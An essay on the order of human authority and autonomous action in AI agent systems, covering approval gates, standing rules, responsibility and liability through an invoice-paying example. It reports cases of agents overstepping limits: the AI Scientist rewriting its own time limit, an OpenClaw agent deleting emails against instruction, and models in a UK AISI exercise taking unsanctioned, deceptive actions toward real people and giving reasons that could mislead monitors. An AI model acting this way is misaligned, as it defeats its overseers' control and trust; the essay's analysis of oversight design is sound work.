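# The order of human authority and autonomous action in AI agent systems

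## What it means for authority to come first

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that turns some of that text into operations such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. When a machine acts for someone, must a person with the right to decide do so before the action, or can that person review it afterwards? The same question arises in managing clerks and pilots.

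Whether human authority comes before an action depends on what "before" refers to. A manager who wrote a payment rule in March made a decision before a payment in June, even though nobody asked the manager about that payment.

### How an agent acts

A language model can request that an invoice be paid, but it cannot pay the invoice itself. It makes the request by outputting a tool call, a structured message that names an operation, such as making a payment, and supplies the details, such as the amount and the account. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the process to developers in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with the tools it could call, receives a tool call back, runs the code itself, returns the output to the model, and then gets either a final answer or more tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same loop with an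 example about failing software tests. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the relevant files, reads them, and requests an edit and another test run. When all the tests pass, it returns plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of calls, with the model adjusting after each result.

An agent's proposed action passes through software that people control before it is executed. According to Anthropic, the model determines which tools to call, while the developer controls whether those calls run. The gate is the point in this process, outside the agent, where a person, rule or program allows or refuses the action, or where software sends it to a person. A refusal does not usually end the work, because the model receives a rejection message as its result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

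The loop also means that nobody has the full list of actions at the start. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes users as delegating both action and discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. One of its examples is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the run. The researchers had rightly set the limit in advance, but they had put it where the agent could try to rewrite it, and a gate has to be placed where the agent can't do that.

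### Capability, authority, autonomy and oversight

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that reads supplier invoices, updates supplier records and makes payments. An invoice for £840 of varnish arrives. The model requests the text of the invoice and then the supplier's record. The invoice gives a new bank account, so the model requests an update to the record and then requests the payment. Only the last step moves money, but the record update determines which account receives it.

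Capability is what the agent is able to do. If the bank connection has no payment limit, the agent can pay £80,000 as easily as £840. Authority is the right to act, given to the agent by someone entitled to give it. The finance manager has told the agent to pay invoices of up to £1,000 that match an order and go to an account already on file. Giving the agent this limited authority is delegation, and the limits are its scope. The agent is capable of making the varnish payment but has no authority to make it, because the account is new. If the agent pays anyway, that is overreach, even if the invoice turns out to be genuine.

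Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding at each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that has only a calculator as a tool but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

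People easily confuse authority with access, which is whatever the software's permissions allow. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the case of a refund within an agent's authorised limit. The access system will allow the refund but cannot determine whether it needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent. In the furniture firm, the login that pays the varnish invoice can also pay a duplicate of it. Authority can also lapse while access remains. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that the conditions that justified a permission when a task began may stop holding while the task runs. If the firm opens a dispute with the varnish supplier at noon, the agent may no longer have authority to pay the supplier, but its bank connection will still work.

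Oversight is the human ability to understand, correct and stop what the agent does. Passi and Singh divide it into knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three because a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. A finance manager may have full authority over an agent but little oversight of it if the screen shows only "processing invoices".

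### Before what?

People can exercise authority at several points. Before deployment, the firm chooses the agent's tools, sets a limit on the bank account and writes rules. Before a task, the manager says which invoices to handle and may look at a plan. Before an action, the gate can hold a particular payment. After the action, someone can read the log and the bank statement.

These points are relative to one another. A Friday review comes after this week's payments and before next week's. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that such periodic review cannot change a decision already made and only affects the system's future behaviour. They add that elapsed time is not what matters. To stop an action, a review must come before the action takes effect, but it can come after the tool call. If the agent files payments all day and the bank releases them at five o'clock,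 a manager who reads the list at four can still stop any of them.

Papers differ somewhat on when human control matters most. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) observes that institutions govern physicians, judges and financial officers by imposing requirements at the point of action, not by monitoring their deliberation. It argues by analogy that controls on agents belong at the point where an agent is about to produce an irreversible effect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions that a principal specifies before the agent starts. The two positions can be combined, since rules specified in advance still have to be enforced at some point, and the obvious one is just before an irreversible action. The analogy with professions is less secure, because requirements may work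 for a financial officer partly because the officer has a career and a reputation to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* notes that agents face no such incentives.

### Four orders

Prior approval is consent to a specific plan or action, given before a person or agent carries it out. The strictest form requires approval for every tool call. If an agent pays invoices, for example, a manager sees the amount, the recipient and the invoice before each payment, then approves or rejects it. No payments go out while the manager is away.

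A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, forbid or require approval for a whole class of actions. Anthropic's software, for instance, lets a developer list tools that can run without a permission prompt and tools that are always blocked, regardless of other settings. The finance manager's rules might allow payments under £1,000 to accounts on file, forbid payments abroad, and require the agent to ask about any change of bank details. The agent can then pay sixty invoices overnight without anyone approving each one, because the manager has already authorised payments of that kind.

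People easily overlook this case when they equate human authority with a human clicking "approve". The manager gives up seeing the particular invoice. The rule also covers cases the manager never imagined, with good or bad results, and its enforcement can be looser than its wording. For example, the same software caps what an agent spends on running the model but checks spending only after each model response arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the cost of that response and of any subsidiary agents still running.

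**Act unless vetoed.** The agent announces the payment, which goes through in thirty minutes unless the manager stops it. Authority comes first here if the manager decided earlier that silence would count as permission for payments of this kind. The arrangement is then a standing rule with a chance to interrupt. If the thirty-minute window is just a software default, the payment may go out without anyone's authority.

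**Act, then review.** The agent pays, and the manager reviews the result afterwards. This too covers two different situations. If the manager told the agent to pay and promised to check on Friday, authority came first and only the check came after the payment. Action came before authority only if Friday is the first time anyone entitled to decide considers whether the agent should make such payments at all.

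Approval differs from a veto, later review or a standing rule in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, the payment never happens. Under a veto or later review it goes ahead, and under a standing rule it goes ahead if the rule allows it. Baum and Laux make this their main distinction. They call a human "in the loop" constitutive, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution, and a human "on the loop" corrective, because that person can prevent or change what the process would otherwise produce. They divide the corrective kind into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory modes, which correspond fairly well to the veto, later review and the standing rule.

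Baum and Laux conclude from this that requiring approval for everything does not by itself provide oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same account and does not count approval given as a matter of routine as oversight. This definition seems a little strict, since a manager who really reads each invoice before approving it is overseeing the agent in the ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux do allow one person to hold both roles. But it does separate permission from scrutiny, which are easily conflated when someone signs off on an action.

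Most real arrangements mix the orders. The furniture maker's agent might read invoices freely, pay small ones by rule, wait for approval before changing bank details, and keep a log for review on Friday. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's approval before changing lanes but sets its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person can adjust the thresholds for braking beforehand.

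### Supervisors, pilots and consent

These ideas predate language models. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who direct machines through computers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) set out five functions of the human supervisor, who plans, instructs the computer (other accounts say "teaches"), monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Feedback is almost immediate within monitoring, slower from intervention back to instruction, and occurs at long intervals from learning back to planning.

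For the invoice agent, planning and teaching mean choosing the task and writing the £1,000 rule. Monitoring and intervening mean watching payments and stopping one. Learning might mean lowering the limit to £500 after a bad month. Sheridan and Hennessy write that, in the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer can act on new information with "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor, which is an older term for a standing rule. Their simplest example of intervention is a veto, in which a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

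Baum and colleagues apply the five functions to AI agents and find that monitoring transfers worst. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its principal reviews each one as the agent handles it, she loses the benefit of having the agent. Supervision therefore shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They also concede that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with clear ground truth, such as whether a valve is open, whereas it can take investigation to establish whether an invoice is legitimate.

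The other half of the vocabulary came from aviation. By about 1990, specialists in cockpit automation distinguished management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or a critical procedure, from management by exception, in which it proceeds unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. That one approval covered the whole descent, so the pilot did not have to approve each movement of the control surfaces.

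On a well-known scale of automation levels, the same distinction falls between level 5, where the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and level 6, where it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux, who quote both levels, criticize the scale for treating a difference in kind as one of degree.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role instead. The table lists their five roles and the order each would imply for the invoice agent.

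| User's role | How the work divides | Order for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the agent helps when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion | Approval before each action |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can edit the work or take over at any point | Agreement on a plan, then a mix of approval and interruption |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Consultation on the plan and at intervals; the user can pause the agent and request changes |
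| Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Standing rules for most payments, approval for the rest |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user has logs and an emergency off-switch | Action, then review |

The difference between a consultant and an approver is subtle. In the researchers' example, an agent writing a report on the economics of generative AI might ask a consultant what the report needs to achieve, whereas it would pick a format and ask an approver to confirm it. The invoice agent could likewise ask which suppliers matter most while cash is short, or it could present a list of twelve payments and wait for a yes. A person decides before the agent pays anyone in both cases, but in the second the agent has already framed the decision.

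These roles measure involvement, which is an imperfect guide to authority. An observer may have no say during the task, but the firm has already exercised authority by choosing the agent's tools and capping its bank account. Feng and colleagues think observer-level agents may be justifiable in closed environments such as simulations, where their actions cannot affect the outside world. At the other end of the scale, a junior clerk acting as operator can approve an £80,000 payment without having the right to do so. The "user" need not be human, since the scheme defines a user as any person or AI system that issues the initial request. An organisation that caps its agents at the approver level must therefore still establish who the approver is and who gave them the authority to approve.

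## The arguments for authority first and for action first

Advocates of authority first usually give one or more of four reasons: some harms can't be undone, an agent may not keep following its instructions, someone has to be responsible for what the agent does, and people don't yet know current models well enough to let them act unsupervised. Others would let agents act first because rules written in advance are often wrong, because much is lost by waiting, and because making people pay for harm can work better than making them ask permission. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since several of the arguments concern different actions or different points in time.

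### Harm that nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone, such as disclosing a secret or deleting the only copy of a file. Review afterwards comes too late for these actions, and a veto may too, because an agent can take many of them before a person steps in. A veto works only if the person notices the problem, decides what to do and gets a stop command to the agent before the action takes effect. If an agent deletes ten files a second and the person needs thirty seconds to stop it, 300 files are lost.

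*Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control*, an essay in the newsletter The Trust Graph, gives the example of a sales agent that drafts and sends an email to a prospective customer and is about to schedule a follow-up meeting. As the email goes out, the agent's principal realises that the customer is in a legal dispute with the company and orders the agent to stop. The agent stops before scheduling the meeting, but the customer already has the email.

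Read strictly, this argument seems to cover nearly every action, because even an ordinary email is irreversible once sent. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, for example if an agent that needs approval overnight misses the deadline for contesting a charge. Advocates of authority first therefore have to consider the size of a harm as well as its permanence. The Trust Graph proposes three classes: actions that software can roll back automatically, actions that people can partly reverse by hand, and irreversible actions, for which a way of compensating victims must exist before the agent may act. This reply seems workable, but someone has to sort the actions beforehand, and sorting them by tool is not enough, because the same email tool can send a lunch invitation or a trade secret.

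The premise about speed is a good reason not to depend on a person who watches and interrupts, but it is no reason to doubt an automatic check. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that builds software for authorising agents' actions, contrasts proposals that agents produce at machine speed with approvals and audits that run at human speed. The paper's prototype, which checks actions automatically, reached its decisions in a median of 2.24 milliseconds on one ordinary computer. Human authority can keep up with an agent when people set standing rules and software applies them before each action.

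### An instruction is not a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to an agent that she had told to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before Yue connected it to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

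According to Dataconomy, the volume of the main inbox triggered a technical process that removed her constraint. This can happen, for example, when software replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary, as it often does on long tasks. An instruction that exists only in that record disappears if the summary omits it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes from the incident that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The argument is that authority limits an agent only if something prevents the agent from exceeding it. A sentence in the model's input does not prevent anything, because it is only one of many influences on what the model does next.

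Yue put authority first, but the form in which she gave it failed. She told the agent what it could do before it did anything, and she still lost the emails. A sceptic could see this as evidence against relying on prior authority, but Yue wanted suggestions, and the agent only needed to read emails to make them. If the email service had refused every deletion until she approved it, the agent could have done the whole job without deleting anything.

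Another reply is that newer models follow instructions more reliably, which would make enforcement less important over time. That is partly right, but agents also take more actions. If an agent follows an instruction 99.9 per cent of the time and has 10,000 occasions to break it, the principal should expect about ten breaches. Enforcement also has a weakness, because a gate applies the rule as written, even when people meant something else. Fatmi leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions outside the system's scope. If the furniture maker's finance manager types £10,000 instead of £1,000 in the rule, the gate will allow a mistaken £9,000 payment every time.

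### Someone must have had the chance to take precautions

Suppose the secretary agent that handles a researcher's correspondence forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The researcher neither chose nor foresaw this, and the agent, as software, cannot answer for its conduct as a human secretary could. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody had the control or foresight that blame normally requires. One argument for authority first is that the gap closes if a person had the chance to take precautions before the agent started work.

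Baum and colleagues argue from three premises. First, people's roles give them duties to guard against certain harms, as drivers must guard against collisions. Second, the rules that a principal gives an agent express what the principal's own role requires, such as keeping a collaborator's work confidential or making time for students. Third, for someone who deploys an agent, guarding against the harm consists of writing and maintaining those rules. They conclude that a principal who does this properly is already carrying out the duty, so nobody needs to add a separate theory of responsibility afterwards.

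If harm occurs, the principal has *strict moral answerability*, a concept from co-author Maximilian Kiener. Being answerable means owing other people one's reasons, which is less than being to blame. The researcher might justify what happened by arguing that the rules were sound and the agent did nothing wrong, or excuse it by conceding that the rules had a gap but arguing that she could not reasonably have known. She may be to blame only if she can do neither. Certain people, including the collaborator whose manuscript leaked, are entitled to demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent forwarded the manuscript. The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Similarly, the researcher must answer even if she did everything her role required.

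David Shoemaker, another philosopher, rejects that last step. He holds that people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against their conduct, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation at hand. Someone who could not have foreseen a harm had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity also counts. The researcher had no chance to catch this email, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks, which is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking.

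The reply works well for a leaked manuscript, because anyone who gives an agent confidential files can foresee leaks of some kind. It works less well when nobody had thought of that type of harm, because the principal then had little more opportunity to prepare for the type than for the particular instance. Baum and colleagues restrict answerability to harms that the principal's role required guarding against. This helps, but people may disagree about what a role requires when the technology is new.

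#### Moral luck

Suppose two researchers write the same sensible rules for identical agents. One agent meets an odd case and leaks a manuscript, while the other never meets such a case. It seems unfair that only the first researcher has to answer for a leak, since both researchers did the same thing. This is the problem of moral luck, in which people's moral standing depends on things outside their control.

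Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts this luck without removing it. The principal's luck now depends on whether the rules happened to anticipate the cases that arose, rather than on whether the agent happened to behave well in one case. Critics may then turn "her rules did not cover this" into "her rules were inadequate". Baum and colleagues reply that answerability does not depend on fault, so the researcher can answer without admitting fault, and luck affects only whether her answer succeeds.

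This defence answers only part of the objection. People demand answers after harm, so the unlucky researcher still has to explain herself and the lucky one doesn't. The people who judge her excuse also know how things turned out, which makes the unusual case look more foreseeable than it was. Baum and colleagues regard some luck as part of occupying a role. That is easier to accept when the person owes only an explanation, as in their account, than it would be if she faced punishment. They treat compensation as a separate question.

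#### The illusion of control

The other objection is that written rules and inspection records can make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. A manager can fill in a template, sign a monthly log and never change anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and concede that their framework does not rule it out. They argue only that the framework makes it easier to recognise, because rules that state reasons look different from a checklist, and reading what an agent did over a month differs from filing its logs. The principal also remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is complete.

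The objection is most serious when a person is called the overseer but lacks the means to oversee. An office worker whose employer chose the agent, fixed its permissions and supplied the rules had no real chance to take precautions, and calling that worker answerable would give the employer someone convenient to blame. The account partly guards against this. If nobody can oversee a system, the principal's duty is not to deploy it yet. If the rules were sound but the software failed to apply them, the provider is answerable, and several parties can each be fully answerable for one harm. Still, Baum and colleagues consider only a single human principal, not an institution, so their account leaves out most companies, including the furniture maker.

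Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows a need for precautions before the agent starts and for revisions as experience accumulates, but not for a person to approve each action.

### How well people know current models

An employer may let an experienced bookkeeper pay bills before anyone checks them, because the employer has a fair idea of how the bookkeeper behaves when nobody is watching. To trust an agent in the same way, people would need to know how it tends to behave, including in situations nobody has tested. Advocates of authority first argue that people don't yet know this, and that until they do, they should decide in advance what an agent can access.

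The main recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten runs agents went beyond the exercise and took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, including attempts at deception. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. Nearly all the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

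These numbers do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route, though agents behaved the same way in some runs without that error. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to behave this way, because it had not been clear that they needed such an instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make models act as people intend. The incident does show that specialists who test models did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity.

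Asking a model about its conduct is a poor way to learn how it tends to act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, letting the model continue its task and separately asking it about the consequences. Mythos 5 often continued in cases where, when asked, it said that continuing would harm real people. In 3 of 25 replays, it continued despite an explicit prohibition in the summary of its earlier work. Six of the seven models compared showed some mismatch between their answers and their conduct, though for three of them the evidence depended on the wording of the question.

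The seventh, a newer model called Opus 5.5, did not continue. Its dispositions may be better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model more often reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. If so, the test measured how the model behaves when it suspects it is being observed, which is not what an employer needs to know. They left another new model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

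Another explanation for the incident is a lack of supervision during the task. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this and several similar incidents at other organisations had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". On this view, the evaluators could have let the agents act as long as someone was watching. The institute's account partly supports Martin. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, whereas a monitor built for the exercise might have blocked the actions sooner.

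But monitoring depends partly on knowing what to look for. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and they warn that such reasoning can make bad behaviour look acceptable to a monitor. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute now both restricts network access more tightly before a test and monitors more closely during it. Using both seems right, because an agent that cannot reach outsiders cannot harm them while the monitor is still working out what is happening.

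### Rules written before use miss what use reveals

The evidence about models also creates a problem for authority first. If testing does not reveal how an agent behaves, the people who write its rules before deployment have poor information. David Collingridge described the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

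One argument for action first is that people learn what the rules should say mainly by watching an agent at work. Rules they write without this knowledge will block harmless actions and permit harmful ones. So, on this view, the agent should act while people watch and correct it, at least at the start.

Decent evidence supports the premise about learning. Yue got weeks of good results with a test inbox, but they gave no sign of what would happen with a larger one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting agents built on a new model work more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviours still came to light only afterwards, in monitored use.

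Other failures become visible only across many decisions. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary agent declines meetings for a week, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar or a peripheral topic. Most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The researcher had never written down that students come first, and she discovers that she holds this view when she sees it violated. She would not have discovered it by reviewing one meeting at a time on an approval screen.

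People also seem reluctant to commit in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. That group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, and most of what got through did so because participants approved it when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the result does not isolate the effect of deciding early. But it suggests that letting people write rules in advance does not ensure that they make the decisions in advance.

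The obvious objection to acting first is the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it. A firm that lets an agent pay invoices for a year may have reassigned its clerk, connected its suppliers' systems and forgotten how the old process worked. By then it knows what rule it should have had, but changing course is expensive. Anyone who uses the dilemma to argue for acting first has to explain how the firm will avoid this.

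Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct when they prove wrong. Agents suit this advice in one respect, because a manager can lower a payment limit in a minute, far faster than anyone could redesign a road network. Baum and colleagues similarly expect the principal to revise the rules after each inspection. But lowering the limit doesn't recover money the agent has already spent. Learning by use is therefore a good argument where each mistake is small and someone will notice it, but a poor one where a single mistake does more harm than the lesson is worth.

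### Waiting has costs

Advocates of action first argue that the lost time and delays from approval are often worse than the mistakes it prevents. If the secretary agent handles forty messages an hour and its principal spends 45 seconds approving each one, she spends half of every hour on approvals. Messages also wait whenever she is asleep or in a meeting.

A rough calculation shows when they are right. The average saving from approval is the chance that an action is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. The cost is the reviewer's time plus any loss from delay. Suppose one in 200 of the furniture maker's small invoices is wrong, each mistake loses £150, and the manager catches 80 per cent of them. Approval then saves an average of 60p an invoice. If checking takes two minutes and the manager's time costs £30 an hour, each check costs £1,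 before counting any loss from late payments.

Suppose that one in fifty requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and the average loss is £5,000. At the same rate of catching mistakes, approval saves an average of £80 a request. A ten-minute phone call to the supplier costs £5 of the manager's time, so the manager should make it.

An objection to this calculation is that the person doing it may not bear the losses. Delay mostly hurts the principal, who wanted the work done, while a mistake can hurt a supplier, a student or a stranger. A principal who counts only their own losses will let the agent act without approval too often. But delay can also hurt other people, such as a bank customer whose stolen card stays usable until Monday because the agent that spotted the theft is waiting for permission to block it.

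Delay is a much stronger argument against asking a person about every action than against authority first, since a standing rule would let the agent block the card at once. But rules take time to write. In Yan's experiment, they cut the number of prompts per person from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce total time once the time spent writing them was included.

### Making people pay for harm afterwards

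A city can prevent fires by inspecting every restaurant kitchen before it opens, or it can make restaurants pay for any fires they cause. The threat of paying is supposed to give owners a reason to buy a fire extinguisher without being ordered to. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two methods in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Advocates of action first can use this comparison to argue that the state could let firms use agents as they see fit and hold the firms liable for the results.

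Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator does, can pay for all the harm they cause, and are likely to be sued for it, and when running the courts costs less than enforcing rules on everyone. He thought that knowledge and administrative costs generally favoured liability, while the risk that people could not pay or would not be sued favoured regulation.

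A firm's limited ability to pay and its chance of escaping liability both affect how much care it has reason to take. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of care, and h the size of the harm. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)·h. But if the firm can pay at most y, and a victim brings a successful claim only with probability q, the firm has a reason to minimise x + q·p(x)·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y.

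Suppose an extra check on an agent costs £300 and lowers the chance of a £100,000 harm to outsiders from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The check prevents £500 of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. If the firm has only £40,000, the check saves it just £200. If it can pay in full but victims bring a successful claim only half the time, the check saves it £250. Either way the check costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm skips it without malice or miscalculation.

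**Knowledge.** The furniture maker knows its suppliers and invoices far better than any regulator, which favours leaving the payment rules to the firm. But the firm may know less than a public institute about risks that come from the model rather than the task. To investigate Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues needed access to the model's full reasoning, permission to switch off safeguards and an agreement with its developer for sharing transcripts, none of which an ordinary business has. This condition therefore favours liability for risks from the task and regulation for risks from the model.

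**Ability to pay.** An agent has no assets, so any claim falls on the people and companies behind it. A small firm can now rent software that repeats one mistake across thousands of customers in an afternoon, so the possible harm can grow much faster than the firm's assets. In this situation, the £40,000 firm skips the check. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have their own reasons to demand precautions. But a law requiring firms to insure before using an agent would itself put authority before action.

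Harm caused by an agent can escape legal claims, because victims can sue only if they know about the harm and can trace it. A student whom the secretary agent keeps turning away may conclude that the researcher is busy. Nobody tells the collaborator that a confidential manuscript has reached half a dozen people. Even when a victim knows about the harm, there may be a dispute about whom to pursue. The Trust Graph describes a hypothetical financial firm whose agent sends an unlawful investment promotion. The model's developer blames the firm's configuration, which included a guideline against such messages but no hard limit. The platform allowed unrestricted emailing, and an employee had asked the agent to contact interested customers. The regulator can fine the firm because financial law already names it as responsible, but in areas without such a law, each party can plausibly blame the others.

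Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts deal only with cases where harm occurred, while a prior rule burdens every action, including the harmless majority. This advantage was large when prior rules meant inspectors and forms. It is smaller where software can check an action in milliseconds, but largely remains where a person must approve the action. Finding out afterwards why an agent acted can also be expensive if nobody kept adequate records.

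Defenders of liability can fix many of these weaknesses by requiring insurance, logs and a named company that accepts claims. But these requirements must be in place before the harm, so the resulting scheme combines advance requirements with liability afterward. Shavell also concluded that combining the two methods is often best.

Liability is also a weaker argument for letting agents act first than it appears. It leaves the choice of precautions to the firm instead of the state, and a firm that fears a large claim may well require its manager to approve every change of bank details.

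### Which actions, and when

| Argument | Actions it covers | When people need to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo some harms | Actions with large effects that no later action repairs | Before the action takes effect, by approval or by a rule at the gate |
| An instruction is not a limit | Anything the principal has forbidden or reserved but the agent's tools still permit | Before deployment or the task, when people set permissions that software then enforces on each action |
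| Someone must have had the chance to take precautions | Harms of a type that the principal's role requires guarding against | Before deployment, and again whenever experience exposes a gap in the rules |
| People do not know current models well enough | Hard, long or unfamiliar tasks in which the agent can affect outsiders | Before the task, when people decide what the agent can reach, with monitoring during it |
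| Use reveals what rules miss | Frequent actions whose mistakes are small, visible and repairable | After the action, within a trial that someone has authorised |
| Waiting has costs | Routine low-stakes actions and urgent protective ones | Before the task, by standing rule, without a pause at each action |
| Liability can replace prior rules | Harms that victims notice and can trace, and that the operator can pay for | After the harm as far as the state is concerned; the firm chooses its own precautions earlier |

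The arguments agree about many actions. The table gives the furniture maker's manager no reason to approve each invoice the agent reads, or to let the agent change a supplier's bank details without asking. The arguments conflict when an action is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose an employee reports a missing laptop at night, and an agent can erase it remotely. Waiting may let a thief read the customer files, but erasing the laptop may destroy the only copy of a week's work when the laptop was only misplaced. A manager's approval could easily come too late, and a review the next morning could not undo the theft or the erasure. The firm has to anticipate such cases and set a rule beforehand, such as allowing the agent to erase a missing laptop only if a backup exists.

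## Delegating authority before a task begins

A rule about erasing missing laptops takes effect only when someone entitled to make it gives it to the agent in a form that software can enforce. If the agent deals with outsiders, such as a bank, they also need a way to verify the agent's authority. Proper delegation therefore requires identifying the principal and the agent, stating the scope, setting an expiry date, issuing a credential that others can verify, recording it, and providing a way to revoke it.

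### From a decision to a credential

People already delegate to ordinary software. When someone lets a calendar application read their flight bookings, they log in to the airline, which issues the application a token, a piece of data that permits only what the person agreed to. The application never receives their password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and an extension called OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both to agents. A bank could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed.

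At the furniture firm, the finance manager would log in to an identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities, and register the invoice agent there. One token identifies her, as in an ordinary login, and another identifies the agent. The agent's token can also describe the agent's limitations. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent can read text but can't process video. The agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials and receives a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video assessment. It suggests a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat about unused information. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limitations, it could have requested that a human review the video.

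An identity provider can confirm that the login belongs to the finance manager, but not that she may commit £12,000 of the firm's money. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can establish an agent's technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the underlying authority or who is legally responsible. The firm still needs its own record of who may delegate which powers.

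The next step is to set the scope of the agent's authority. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use. "Pay this month's timber invoices" describes a task, while "read this folder and pay up to £1,000 from this account" limits resources. They would rely mainly on resource limits written in a structured, machine-readable form, because ordinary software can enforce these even when an attacker has tricked the model. Plain language is easier to write and captures more nuance, but a phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague to enforce. The manager could write the limits in English, have a model translate them into structured rules, and correct the translation before it takes effect.

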